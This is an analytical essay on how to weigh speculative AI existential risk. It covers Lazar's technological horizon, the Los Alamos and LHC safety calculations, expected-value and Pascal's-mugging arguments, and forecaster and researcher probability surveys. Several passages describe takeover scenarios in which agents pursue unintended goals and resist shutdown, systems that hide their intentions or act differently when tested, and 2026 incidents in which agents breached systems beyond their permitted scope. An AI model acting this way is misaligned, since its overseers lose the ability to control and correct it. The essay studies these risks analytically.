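Nordmann thought the public had handled global warming better. People first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. His later discussion paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, drew the distinction more precisely. Firefighters who train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power plant are preparing for surprises in the world as they know it, because versions of such accidents have happened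 before. It is much harder to ask what could plausibly happen in a future world that is itself only more or less plausible, a problem he called "plausibility squared". He thought that asking such questions could also make people overlook what already existed. For example, policy makers who expected the latest research to determine the future of energy failed to notice fracking, which was an old idea.

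Requiring precedents is sensible for ordinary accidents, but it would exclude every new kind of danger. The political scientist David Guston worried that an "ethical ostrich" who ignored the future might help to perpetuate present injustices. Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about technology if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he doesn't count it as applied ethics.

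### The technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar proposes a way to tell which speculation is responsible in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He admits that predictions about technology have a poor record, and he thinks some people were premature in expecting synthetic content to destroy democratic institutions on its own. But he also describes a warning he believes worked. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, so developers could correct for it. The harm has so far been smaller than the research literature suggested, and Lazar gives the researchers much of the credit. This is hard to confirm, because a successful warning and a false alarm can look the same afterwards.

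His *technological horizon* is the boundary of the possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and society. To decide whether transformative AI lies within it, he asks whether such AI will probably arise from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will still look roughly as it does now when it arrives. If either answer is no, the possibilities multiply and people have little to guide them. Inside the horizon, people can identify particular hazards and change the design of systems without predicting how everything will turn out.

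The claim that agents will act outside their instructions is easy to classify. An *agent* here is an AI system that carries out complex tasks without direct human supervision. Companies build agents from existing language models and run them on existing networks, so the answer to both questions is yes. Lazar also uses agents as his clear case.

The claim that AI will automate AI research is harder to place because it has a modest version and a bolder one. The modest version is well within the horizon, since AI systems already carry out research tasks under human direction at the companies that would automate the work. In the bolder version, each generation of systems designs a better one, until they are far beyond human ability. After several generations, there would be little reason to expect the systems to resemble today's. Lazar compares predicting the results of unconstrained scientific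 progress to predicting what would happen if someone asked a genie for infinite wishes. The modest version could justify monitoring how much of the research AI does, but nobody knows enough about the later stages of the bolder version to plan for them in detail.

Whether a machine takeover is too speculative to act on depends on how the scenario is described. Lazar criticises theorists who think they can know that a superintelligence would end human life without knowing anything about the world it appears in. In a more careful version, companies give agents like today's access to networks, money and other agents, the agents pursue something their developers did not intend, and people cannot withdraw the access in time. This version starts from things that already exist. Its least supported step is the last, which requires the agents to defeat an organised effort to stop them.

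Lazar sees a non-trivial chance that transformative AI will arrive within a decade, probably from today's leading companies and with an architecture much like that of today's models. He accepts that reasonable experts disagree. He concludes that people should study such AI now, which is a weaker claim than saying they should restrict it.

Some dangers are real before people understand them, as the harm from refrigerator coolant was in 1950. How well people understand a scenario is therefore probably a better guide to which measures make sense than to whether there is a danger. Until they understand a hazard well enough to design a specific safeguard, they can only collect evidence, keep their options open and make society more resilient.

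### The review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined whether academic writers on existential risk from AI had made their scenarios plausible. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 entries, removed 45 duplicates and read the abstracts of the remaining 188. This left 110 papers to read in full, of which they excluded 29. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the final 81, using the same list of questions.

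The reviewers concluded that the literature was fragmented and full of bold but often unsubstantiated claims. Many authors defined AI by comparing it with humans, and many linked loss of control to consciousness or similar mental states, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Estimates of probabilities and dates were very common, and the reviewers thought these gave guesses "an aura of perceived objectivity". Almost nobody discussed what advanced AI would depend on, such as chips, investment, data centres and politics. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that accelerating growth in machine intelligence would run into resource limits and the laws of physics.

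The reviewers recommend focusing on the conditions the worst imaginable outcome would require, rather than on the outcome itself. They suggest testing a scenario by asking, for example, whether its author assumes that AI's abilities will grow exponentially, says who owns the infrastructure, or has a financial interest in drawing attention to the subject.

These are good questions, and they apply equally to people who predict that nothing will go wrong. Chatham House, a British policy institute, similarly advises governments to say openly when a policy rests on an assumption, and to ignore any expected benefit of an AI system that depends on a technical breakthrough nobody has achieved. It still advises them to plan for the worst.

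Defenders of existential-risk research could answer that the review missed much of their case. The reviewers cite an observation that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, and they acknowledge that their databases do not cover every view. Their search also predates the evidence of 2025 and 2026. The point about consciousness does not affect the usual argument, which is about what a system does rather than what it feels. Even *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile overview of the field, describes a prominent scenario in which a powerful system disregards human values because its reasoning is simplistic, without any will to power.

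The reviewers also go beyond their evidence when they call these futures "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize. They show that many authors argued badly, but a badly argued conclusion can still be true. Still, when careful readers find so little support in 81 papers, that is some reason to be less confident in the more elaborate scenarios.

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) gives a more general defence in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He criticises a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that the editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss the fears of leading AI scientists with the confidence that such high stakes require.

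He compares their attitude to NASA's before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' rough estimate was far more accurate.

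But the *Challenger* engineers had helped to design the part they were worried about, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a future AI system, as Price acknowledges. He argues persuasively that people should investigate a danger on slight evidence if it is grave enough, but such evidence may not justify an expensive remedy. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatened the species. It is unclear whether anyone could show that a technology was that safe.

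### Two catastrophes that physicists checked by calculation

Physicists designing the first atomic bombs worried that an explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. They did calculations on this before the first test in July 1945. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in an August 1946 Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

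A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, and the same holds for nuclear reactions in air. The three physicists therefore compared the energy that reactions between nitrogen nuclei could release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. They did not know exactly how readily the nuclei would react, so they assumed a rate they considered extravagantly high. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at an extremely high temperature, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that point. They also identified another energy loss that would widen the margin.

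A factor of 1.6 is a small margin when the atmosphere is at stake, and "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. But the argument only had to show that a condition necessary for the catastrophe would not hold, even on assumptions that favoured it. It did not have to predict everything a bomb would do.

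The second case is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine at the CERN laboratory near Geneva that smashes protons together. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. CERN's management commissioned a safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, in which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) pointed out that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth throughout its history without destroying it, some with more energy than the LHC can produce.

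About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays energetic enough to match collisions in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The surface measures about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so the whole planet receives some 250,000 a second. Over 4.5 billion years, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, this comes to roughly 3.5 × 10²² collisions. The LHC's two main detectors were to observe about 10¹⁷ collisions each. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of more than a hundred thousand LHC programmes.

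The argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates is likely to be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas a black hole made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered that most such black holes would carry an electric charge, and the Earth would stop charged ones even at high speed. Giddings and Mangano (2008) addressed neutral ones in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser than the Earth. If such black holes could destroy the Earth within the Sun's lifetime, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars long before they reached their known ages.

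All this was a backup, since physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost at once, although nobody has observed this directly. R. Plaga published an objection to the reasoning in August 2008, and a reply, *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), appeared the same month. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) set out to repeat the safety analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

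### The chance that the calculation is wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists had published no odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number as the probability of disaster. An expert's calculation gives the probability on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X means that the catastrophe occurs and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

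P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe very unlikely, and puts this at one in a thousand as well. Then:

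P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report's figure had been 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion, the total would still have been about one in a million. Once a calculated risk is far smaller than the risk from a flawed argument, lowering it further barely changes the total.

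The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers in a large medical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also report that hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. In 1954, the designers of the bomb used in the Castle Bravo test expected it to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react.

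When the calculated risk is almost zero, the true risk can't be much lower, so an error in the calculation matters mainly because the true risk could be higher. A better remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each argument has an independent one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are flawed is still one in a thousand, the added risk falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

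The case for the LHC's safety is strong because it combines the expected evaporation of black holes with the survival of the Earth and of dense stars. These arguments are not wholly independent, because they share some physics and authors. The formula does not imply that the LHC carried a one in a million risk, because a mistake in the safety review would not have made dangerous black holes likely, and the probability of disaster after such a mistake might be far below one in a thousand.

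### Why nobody has such a calculation for AI

The Los Alamos physicists knew the laws that govern how hot gas gains and loses energy. Developers have no comparable theory for predicting what goals or habits a model will acquire in training, or what a much more capable one could do. No one knows of a simple condition, like energy gains exceeding losses, that a takeover would have to meet. Thorstad's limits on growth might become part of such a condition, but a system could be dangerous even if its growth were limited.

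Advanced AI also has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence for the LHC's safety, in which natural collisions amounted to a hundred thousand trials on planets that people can inspect. Years of safe use of weaker AI systems are poor evidence about stronger ones, just as low-energy collisions would not have shown whether the LHC was safe.

The outcome also depends on what people do. Companies may add safeguards after a warning or remove them to keep up with a rival, whereas nitrogen nuclei react the same way whatever physicists write about them. A capable system might also behave differently if it could tell someone was testing it.

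The published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are therefore judgements, and most of them are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for the possibility that an argument is flawed makes little difference to a moderately high risk, perhaps moving it from 10 percent to 10.001 percent. With AI, the doubt is about the basis for the initial estimate. Without a calculation, nobody can give the kind of reassurance that physicists gave about the collider, although the lack of one does not show that AI is dangerous.

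### The agent incidents of 2026

Without a calculation, people have to rely on what existing systems do. In 2026 leading developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents reached real computer systems without permission. Some happened during security tests in which the agents were supposed to attack only practice targets.

The incidents settle one of the three claims, since agents have sometimes acted outside the limits their developers intended, and barriers that developers relied on have failed. Outsiders who had not agreed to any test bore some of the consequences. By Nordmann's own reasoning, people who prepare for more such intrusions are like the firefighters, because similar events have already happened. These incidents are enough to justify stricter isolation of agents, closer monitoring and a duty to report. Some developers also paused part of their work.

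The incidents are much weaker evidence of a coming takeover. An agent can break into a computer without seeking power, because it takes its task too literally or because somebody set up the test badly. Breaking into a system is also far easier than keeping control of it while people try to shut the agent down. Nobody can tell from a list of incidents how often agents behave this way unless developers also report how many runs went without trouble.

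Suppose a person thinks there is a 5 percent chance that agents will eventually escape human control. This person puts the probability of incidents like these at 80 percent if the danger is real and 40 percent if it is not, since careless testing could also produce them. The incidents then double the odds of escape from 1:19 to 2:19, which raises the probability to about 9.5 percent. Someone who thought the incidents almost equally likely either way would barely change their mind. The figures are only illustrative, but the example shows how two people can accept the same reports and still disagree about a takeover.

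### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Another of Nordmann's reasons for avoiding remote scenarios was that "ethical concern is a scarce resource". Many critics of existential-risk research say the same about AI, fearing that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased decisions, misinformation and the power of large companies. Lazar replies that whether concern for one problem reduces concern for another is an empirical question.

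In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductory texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how great their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three measures.

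The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing such harms. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

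One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the larger third experiment, perceived impact was 0.11 points higher with the existential headlines, a difference that could easily be chance.

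The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, since participants saw five headlines and answered straight away. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about harms closer to their own lives, such as losing a job.

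Bareis and colleagues worry mainly about politicians' attention, and this objection is harder to dismiss because a legislature has limited time and staff, even if a person can worry about two things at once. Some measures would address both present and future risks. A rule limiting what AI agents can access, for example, would protect a hospital's computers this year and might later help contain a more dangerous system. A bill aimed only at models that do not yet exist would compete more directly with one about biased hiring software, and Hoes and Gilardi did not study how legislators choose between such bills.

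## Small probabilities of very large losses

A town below a leaking dam may be right to pay for repairs even if the dam will probably hold, because a breach would drown many people. Many supporters of precaution reason about AI the same way. As Druzin and colleagues point out, most experts who warn of an existential threat claim only that nobody can dismiss it, not that it is very probable.

The *expected loss* from a danger is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of $500, so a repair that removes the danger for $200 is worth buying. For AI, the argument runs as follows:

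1. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would be a vast loss.
2. The probability of such a catastrophe is not negligible.
3. Some available measure would lower this probability.
4. The measure costs less than the expected loss it would avert.
5. People should therefore take the measure.

The conclusion also relies on an unstated rule that people should choose the option with the best expected result. Some critics accept the premises but reject this rule.

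The benefit of a measure depends on how much it lowers the probability of disaster, not on how high that probability was. Cutting a risk from 20 percent to 19.9 percent saves as many expected lives as cutting it from 0.1 percent to zero. But no measure can remove more risk than there is, so if the danger is tiny, even a perfect safeguard achieves little.

### Counting only people now alive

Suppose a measure lowers the risk that everyone in a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, will die in an AI catastrophe. The reduction is 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand:

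340,000,000 × 0.001 = 340,000 expected lives

Consider a precautionary measure with a one in a thousand chance of saving everyone in the United States. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, based on what people accept for taking small risks. If 10,000 workers each take an extra $1,000 for a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they receive $10 million in total for one expected death. The measure would prevent about 340,000 deaths in expectation, so at that value it is worth about $3.4 trillion.

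Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use this kind of calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already apply to road safety and clean air, supports far more spending against catastrophe than the United States now undertakes, even without unusual moral views about the distant future. They describe a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and, in their judgement, cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. On the figures above, the benefit would be more than eight times the cost.

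The dollar value placed on a life is open to question. A benefit of $3.4 trillion comes to $10,000 per person, or $40,000 for a family of four, and many families could not pay that much for a one-in-a-thousand reduction in risk. But even if the true benefit were a fifth as large, it would still exceed $400 billion.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is harder to defend, because Shulman and Thornley have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate how well such measures work. If the true reduction were a hundredth of what they assume, the package would fail the test. So they show that a government can justify heavy spending without caring about the distant future, provided that it has measures that work.

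### Adding future generations

Human extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated that there could be 10¹⁶ future lives if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century. He thought the number would be vastly greater if people settled other planets or if minds could run on computers.

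On the smallest of these estimates, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be worth ten trillion lives.

With numbers this large, the fourth premise hardly matters, because almost no measure would do as much harm as the loss of ten trillion lives. Counting future people equally also makes extinction far worse than a disaster that kills 99 percent of living people, since the survivors might eventually rebuild. The two are almost equally bad if only living people count. Bostrom concluded that people who want to do good for humanity as a whole should give priority to reducing existential risk.

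There are two common objections to this step. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that a person who never exists loses nothing. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people who die in it but not bad for those who would have been born later. Others would discount later benefits, as economists do with money. At 2 percent a year, a life saved 500 years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life saved today. Many philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they come later, but nearly everyone accepts discounting for the chance that the later people will never exist.

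Shulman and Thornley think governments should do what cost-benefit analysis supports for their present citizens, and spend the small extra amount those citizens would willingly pay to help later generations. They think taxing people heavily for the sake of the distant future would be unacceptable in a democracy.

### Pascal's mugging

A rule that multiplies probabilities by losses can lead to absurd decisions when the losses have no limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue two years later. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet, promising to use magic to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger promises more.

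Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) that a mugger has magical powers. If the mugger promises him 10¹⁸ extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet, the expected gain is 1,000 days, which is worth far more than the wallet. Anyone who always maximizes expected value should hand over the wallet, and should do so again for any other mugger who makes this offer.

Critics say that the case for preventing extinction has the same form. Bostrom's millionth of one percentage point is a chance of one in 100 million, and it seems important only because he multiplies it by 10¹⁶ lives. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it implies that any guaranteed benefit is worth giving up for a minute chance of a large enough one.

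The obvious reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that forecasters' estimates of the danger from AI are far higher than one in a quadrillion. Somebody dies on American roads for about every 80 million miles that people drive, so a ten-mile trip carries roughly a one in 8 million chance of a death. Drivers who put on a seat belt for such a trip aren't falling for Pascal's mugging, and a government that can cut a risk by one in a thousand is dealing with a much larger probability. The reply is weaker for a donor who gives $100 to a research group, because the chance that this gift prevents extinction could be very small.

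Others would change the rule and ignore any probability below some limit. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000. But people could then reject a worthwhile measure by dividing it into parts small enough to ignore. If 100 agencies contributed equally to reducing a risk by 1 in 1,000, each agency's share would be 1 in 100,000, and all of them could decide to do nothing. Thoma's smoker makes the same mistake by ignoring the small risk from each cigarette.

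Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), explain why every way of handling such gambles has an implausible consequence. Suppose someone is certain of a good outcome and can exchange it for a 99 percent chance of one a million times better. That looks like a good trade, and so does each further trade that makes the prize a million times better and lowers the chance of winning by 1 percent. After 2,000 trades the chance of winning is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Someone who accepts every trade is a fanatic, who gives up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. To avoid this, they must at some point refuse a prize a million times better because the chance of winning it is 1 percent lower. The only alternative is to hold that each gamble is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

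The calculation for living people uses a moderate probability and a loss with a known limit, so one can accept it without solving this paradox. The paradox matters much more for arguments that rely on 10¹⁶ future lives to justify a precaution whose estimated reduction in risk is tiny.

### Thorstad's objection about later risks

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count and that expected value is the right rule, but he thinks Bostrom's conclusion is exaggerated. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he points out that saving humanity from one danger yields a billion years of life only if nothing else destroys it first.

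His simplest model has a constant risk of extinction, r, in every century, and v lives in each century that humanity survives. If a measure lowers this century's risk by an amount d, the expected gain is:

d × v × (1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …) = d × v ÷ r

The first term in brackets is the present century, the second is the next century multiplied by the chance of surviving it, and so on. If the risk is 20 percent in each century, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which equals 5. People who survive this century can therefore expect the equivalent of five centuries in all, rather than ten million.

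At Bostrom's figure of a billion lives a century, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is then worth 0.001 × 5 × 1,000,000,000, or 5 million lives. Bostrom's method gave ten trillion for the same reduction, two million times as many. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life. Many people who warn most urgently about extinction also expect humanity to remain in great danger in later centuries. On Thorstad's model, that later danger would make it less valuable to reduce the risk in this century.

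The numbers are enormous only if humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which the risk falls almost to nothing. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century must stay below about one in 14 million. Some people expect such a fall because settlements on other planets could survive a disaster on Earth, or because a safe and very capable AI could guard against the remaining dangers. Thorstad finds the arguments for such a steep and lasting fall weak.

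A defender of Bostrom can answer that the fall in risk need not be probable. If there is only a 1 percent chance that humanity will become safe for a billion years, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is still worth about 100 billion expected lives. This is a fair answer, but nearly all the value then comes from a single optimistic scenario, which makes the argument less appealing to people suspicious of fanaticism. Thorstad's objection seems to succeed against anyone who quotes Bostrom's totals without defending the time of perils. It does not affect the estimate of 340,000 expected lives, because that calculation counts people who already exist.

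### What forecasters and researchers estimate

The second premise requires a probability, and no one can calculate it the way physicists did for the collider. Several organisations have asked people for their judgement instead.

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together specialists in the various risks and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants debated the questions and tried to persuade one another. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 percent and 2.13 percent.

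Months of argument had barely moved the two groups closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project that the institute tried next, with 22 people who disagreed sharply. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

The superforecasters' record is a limited reason to trust them on long-term risks, because it comes from questions that were resolved within a few years, and they did badly on AI. In the tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected this in 2030. It happened in 2025. Underestimating the speed of progress doesn't prove that they underestimated the danger, but anyone who thought the danger was far off should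 probably worry more now.

AI researchers give higher figures. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them four times and published its newest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the group sent invitations in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses for people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent responded, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis. Their median estimate of the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a median of 5 percent from the previous year's survey of 2,778 researchers.

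In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania looks at the spread of the same answers. A quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less, and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. He says outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but complains that this field can't agree on anything.

Critics suspect that worried people are more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds with data from the 2023 survey, whose invitation did not mention risk. People who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of such machines gave the same median as the whole group, 5 percent, which is good evidence that activists did not produce the figure. People who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

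The way people are asked to state a probability may greatly affect their estimates. In one experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would enter 0 or 1 percent rather than 5, and that nobody is known to have repeated the result.

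In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put this risk at 2 percent if AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if it matches the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

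A panel of more than 270 experts also gave a figure of 10 percent, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, in an assessment published by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. But this was the probability that, without further safeguards, an event within five years would kill over a million people or cost over $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the cost threshold, with about $125 billion of damage in 2005. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which appears to describe the same panel, lists 272 experts, of whom 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years. People who choose to study a danger for years probably take it more seriously than most people do.

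| Respondents | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
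| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Experts in NDTV's report, 2026 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the probability of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of 50 percent from the researcher Geoffrey Irving, with no time frame. It also cites a reported estimate of 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

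That condition matters because a low estimate may come from somebody who expects governments to step in. As one of Hanania's readers observes, citing such an estimate as a reason for governments to do nothing would be a mistake.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also exactly 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent for the models and from 0 to 70 percent for the researchers surveyed in 2023. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the published polls, so their agreement adds nothing to the evidence.

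The researchers' 10 percent estimate needs adjusting before it is used in the calculation for 340 million people, because the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as death. Nobody knows how the respondents divided their answer between the two. The lower estimates for extinction by 2100 suit the calculation better, and even a 0.38 percent risk is large enough for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

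### Building an estimate from survival stories

Instead of asking for one number, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the question into parts. They ask how humanity could survive, and find four main routes:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
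- *Alignment*: people build such AI, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would.

Humanity perishes only if all four routes fail. The probability of doom is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. Someone who gives each route a 50 percent chance of success gets a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent.

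Each route's chance of success has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier routes have failed. People might have failed to align a system because it was good at hiding its intentions, which would also make oversight harder. If oversight then had only a 10 percent chance of success, the probability that every route fails would rise from 6.25 to 11.25 percent.

A pessimist who gives every route a 10 percent chance of success gets a 66 percent chance of doom, and an optimist who gives each 90 percent gets 0.01 percent. The pessimist's estimate of doom is 6,561 times the optimist's, because multiplying the chances of failure turns moderate disagreements about each route into an enormous disagreement about the overall risk. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to the chance of survival, where the two estimates differ by a factor of less than three.

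Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist's confidence is unreasonable, since every route to survival faces serious obstacles. A ban, for example, would need agreement among countries that would each gain by breaking it. They conclude that the probability of doom is at least 5 percent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance can get below 5 percent only by giving alignment and oversight together more than a 75 percent chance of working if neither plateau happens.

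This helps show where two people disagree, but the total depends partly on how the list is drawn up. Somebody who knew nothing and gave every route 50 percent would get 12.5 percent with three routes and about 3 percent with five. The paper acknowledges that there may be other routes. It also counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom and covers a few thousand years, so its 5 percent is not comparable with the tournament's figures for 2100.

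Unlike the surveys, the method can also show how much a measure might achieve. Suppose better monitoring raises the chance that oversight succeeds by two percentage points. For the person who began with 50 percent everywhere, the probability of doom falls by 0.25 percentage points, from 6.25 to 6 percent. For the optimist, it falls by only 0.002 points. If doom meant the death of everyone now alive, even the optimist's reduction would save an expected 6,800 lives among 340 million people, worth $68 billion. But the two-point increase is an assumption, and evidence for it would have to come from research on monitoring.

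### Whether the estimates are too unreliable for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability: counting past cases, calculating from a theory, and subjective judgement. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI to count and no theory like the physicists' to calculate from, which leaves only subjective judgement. They regard such a judgement as a feeling expressed as a number.

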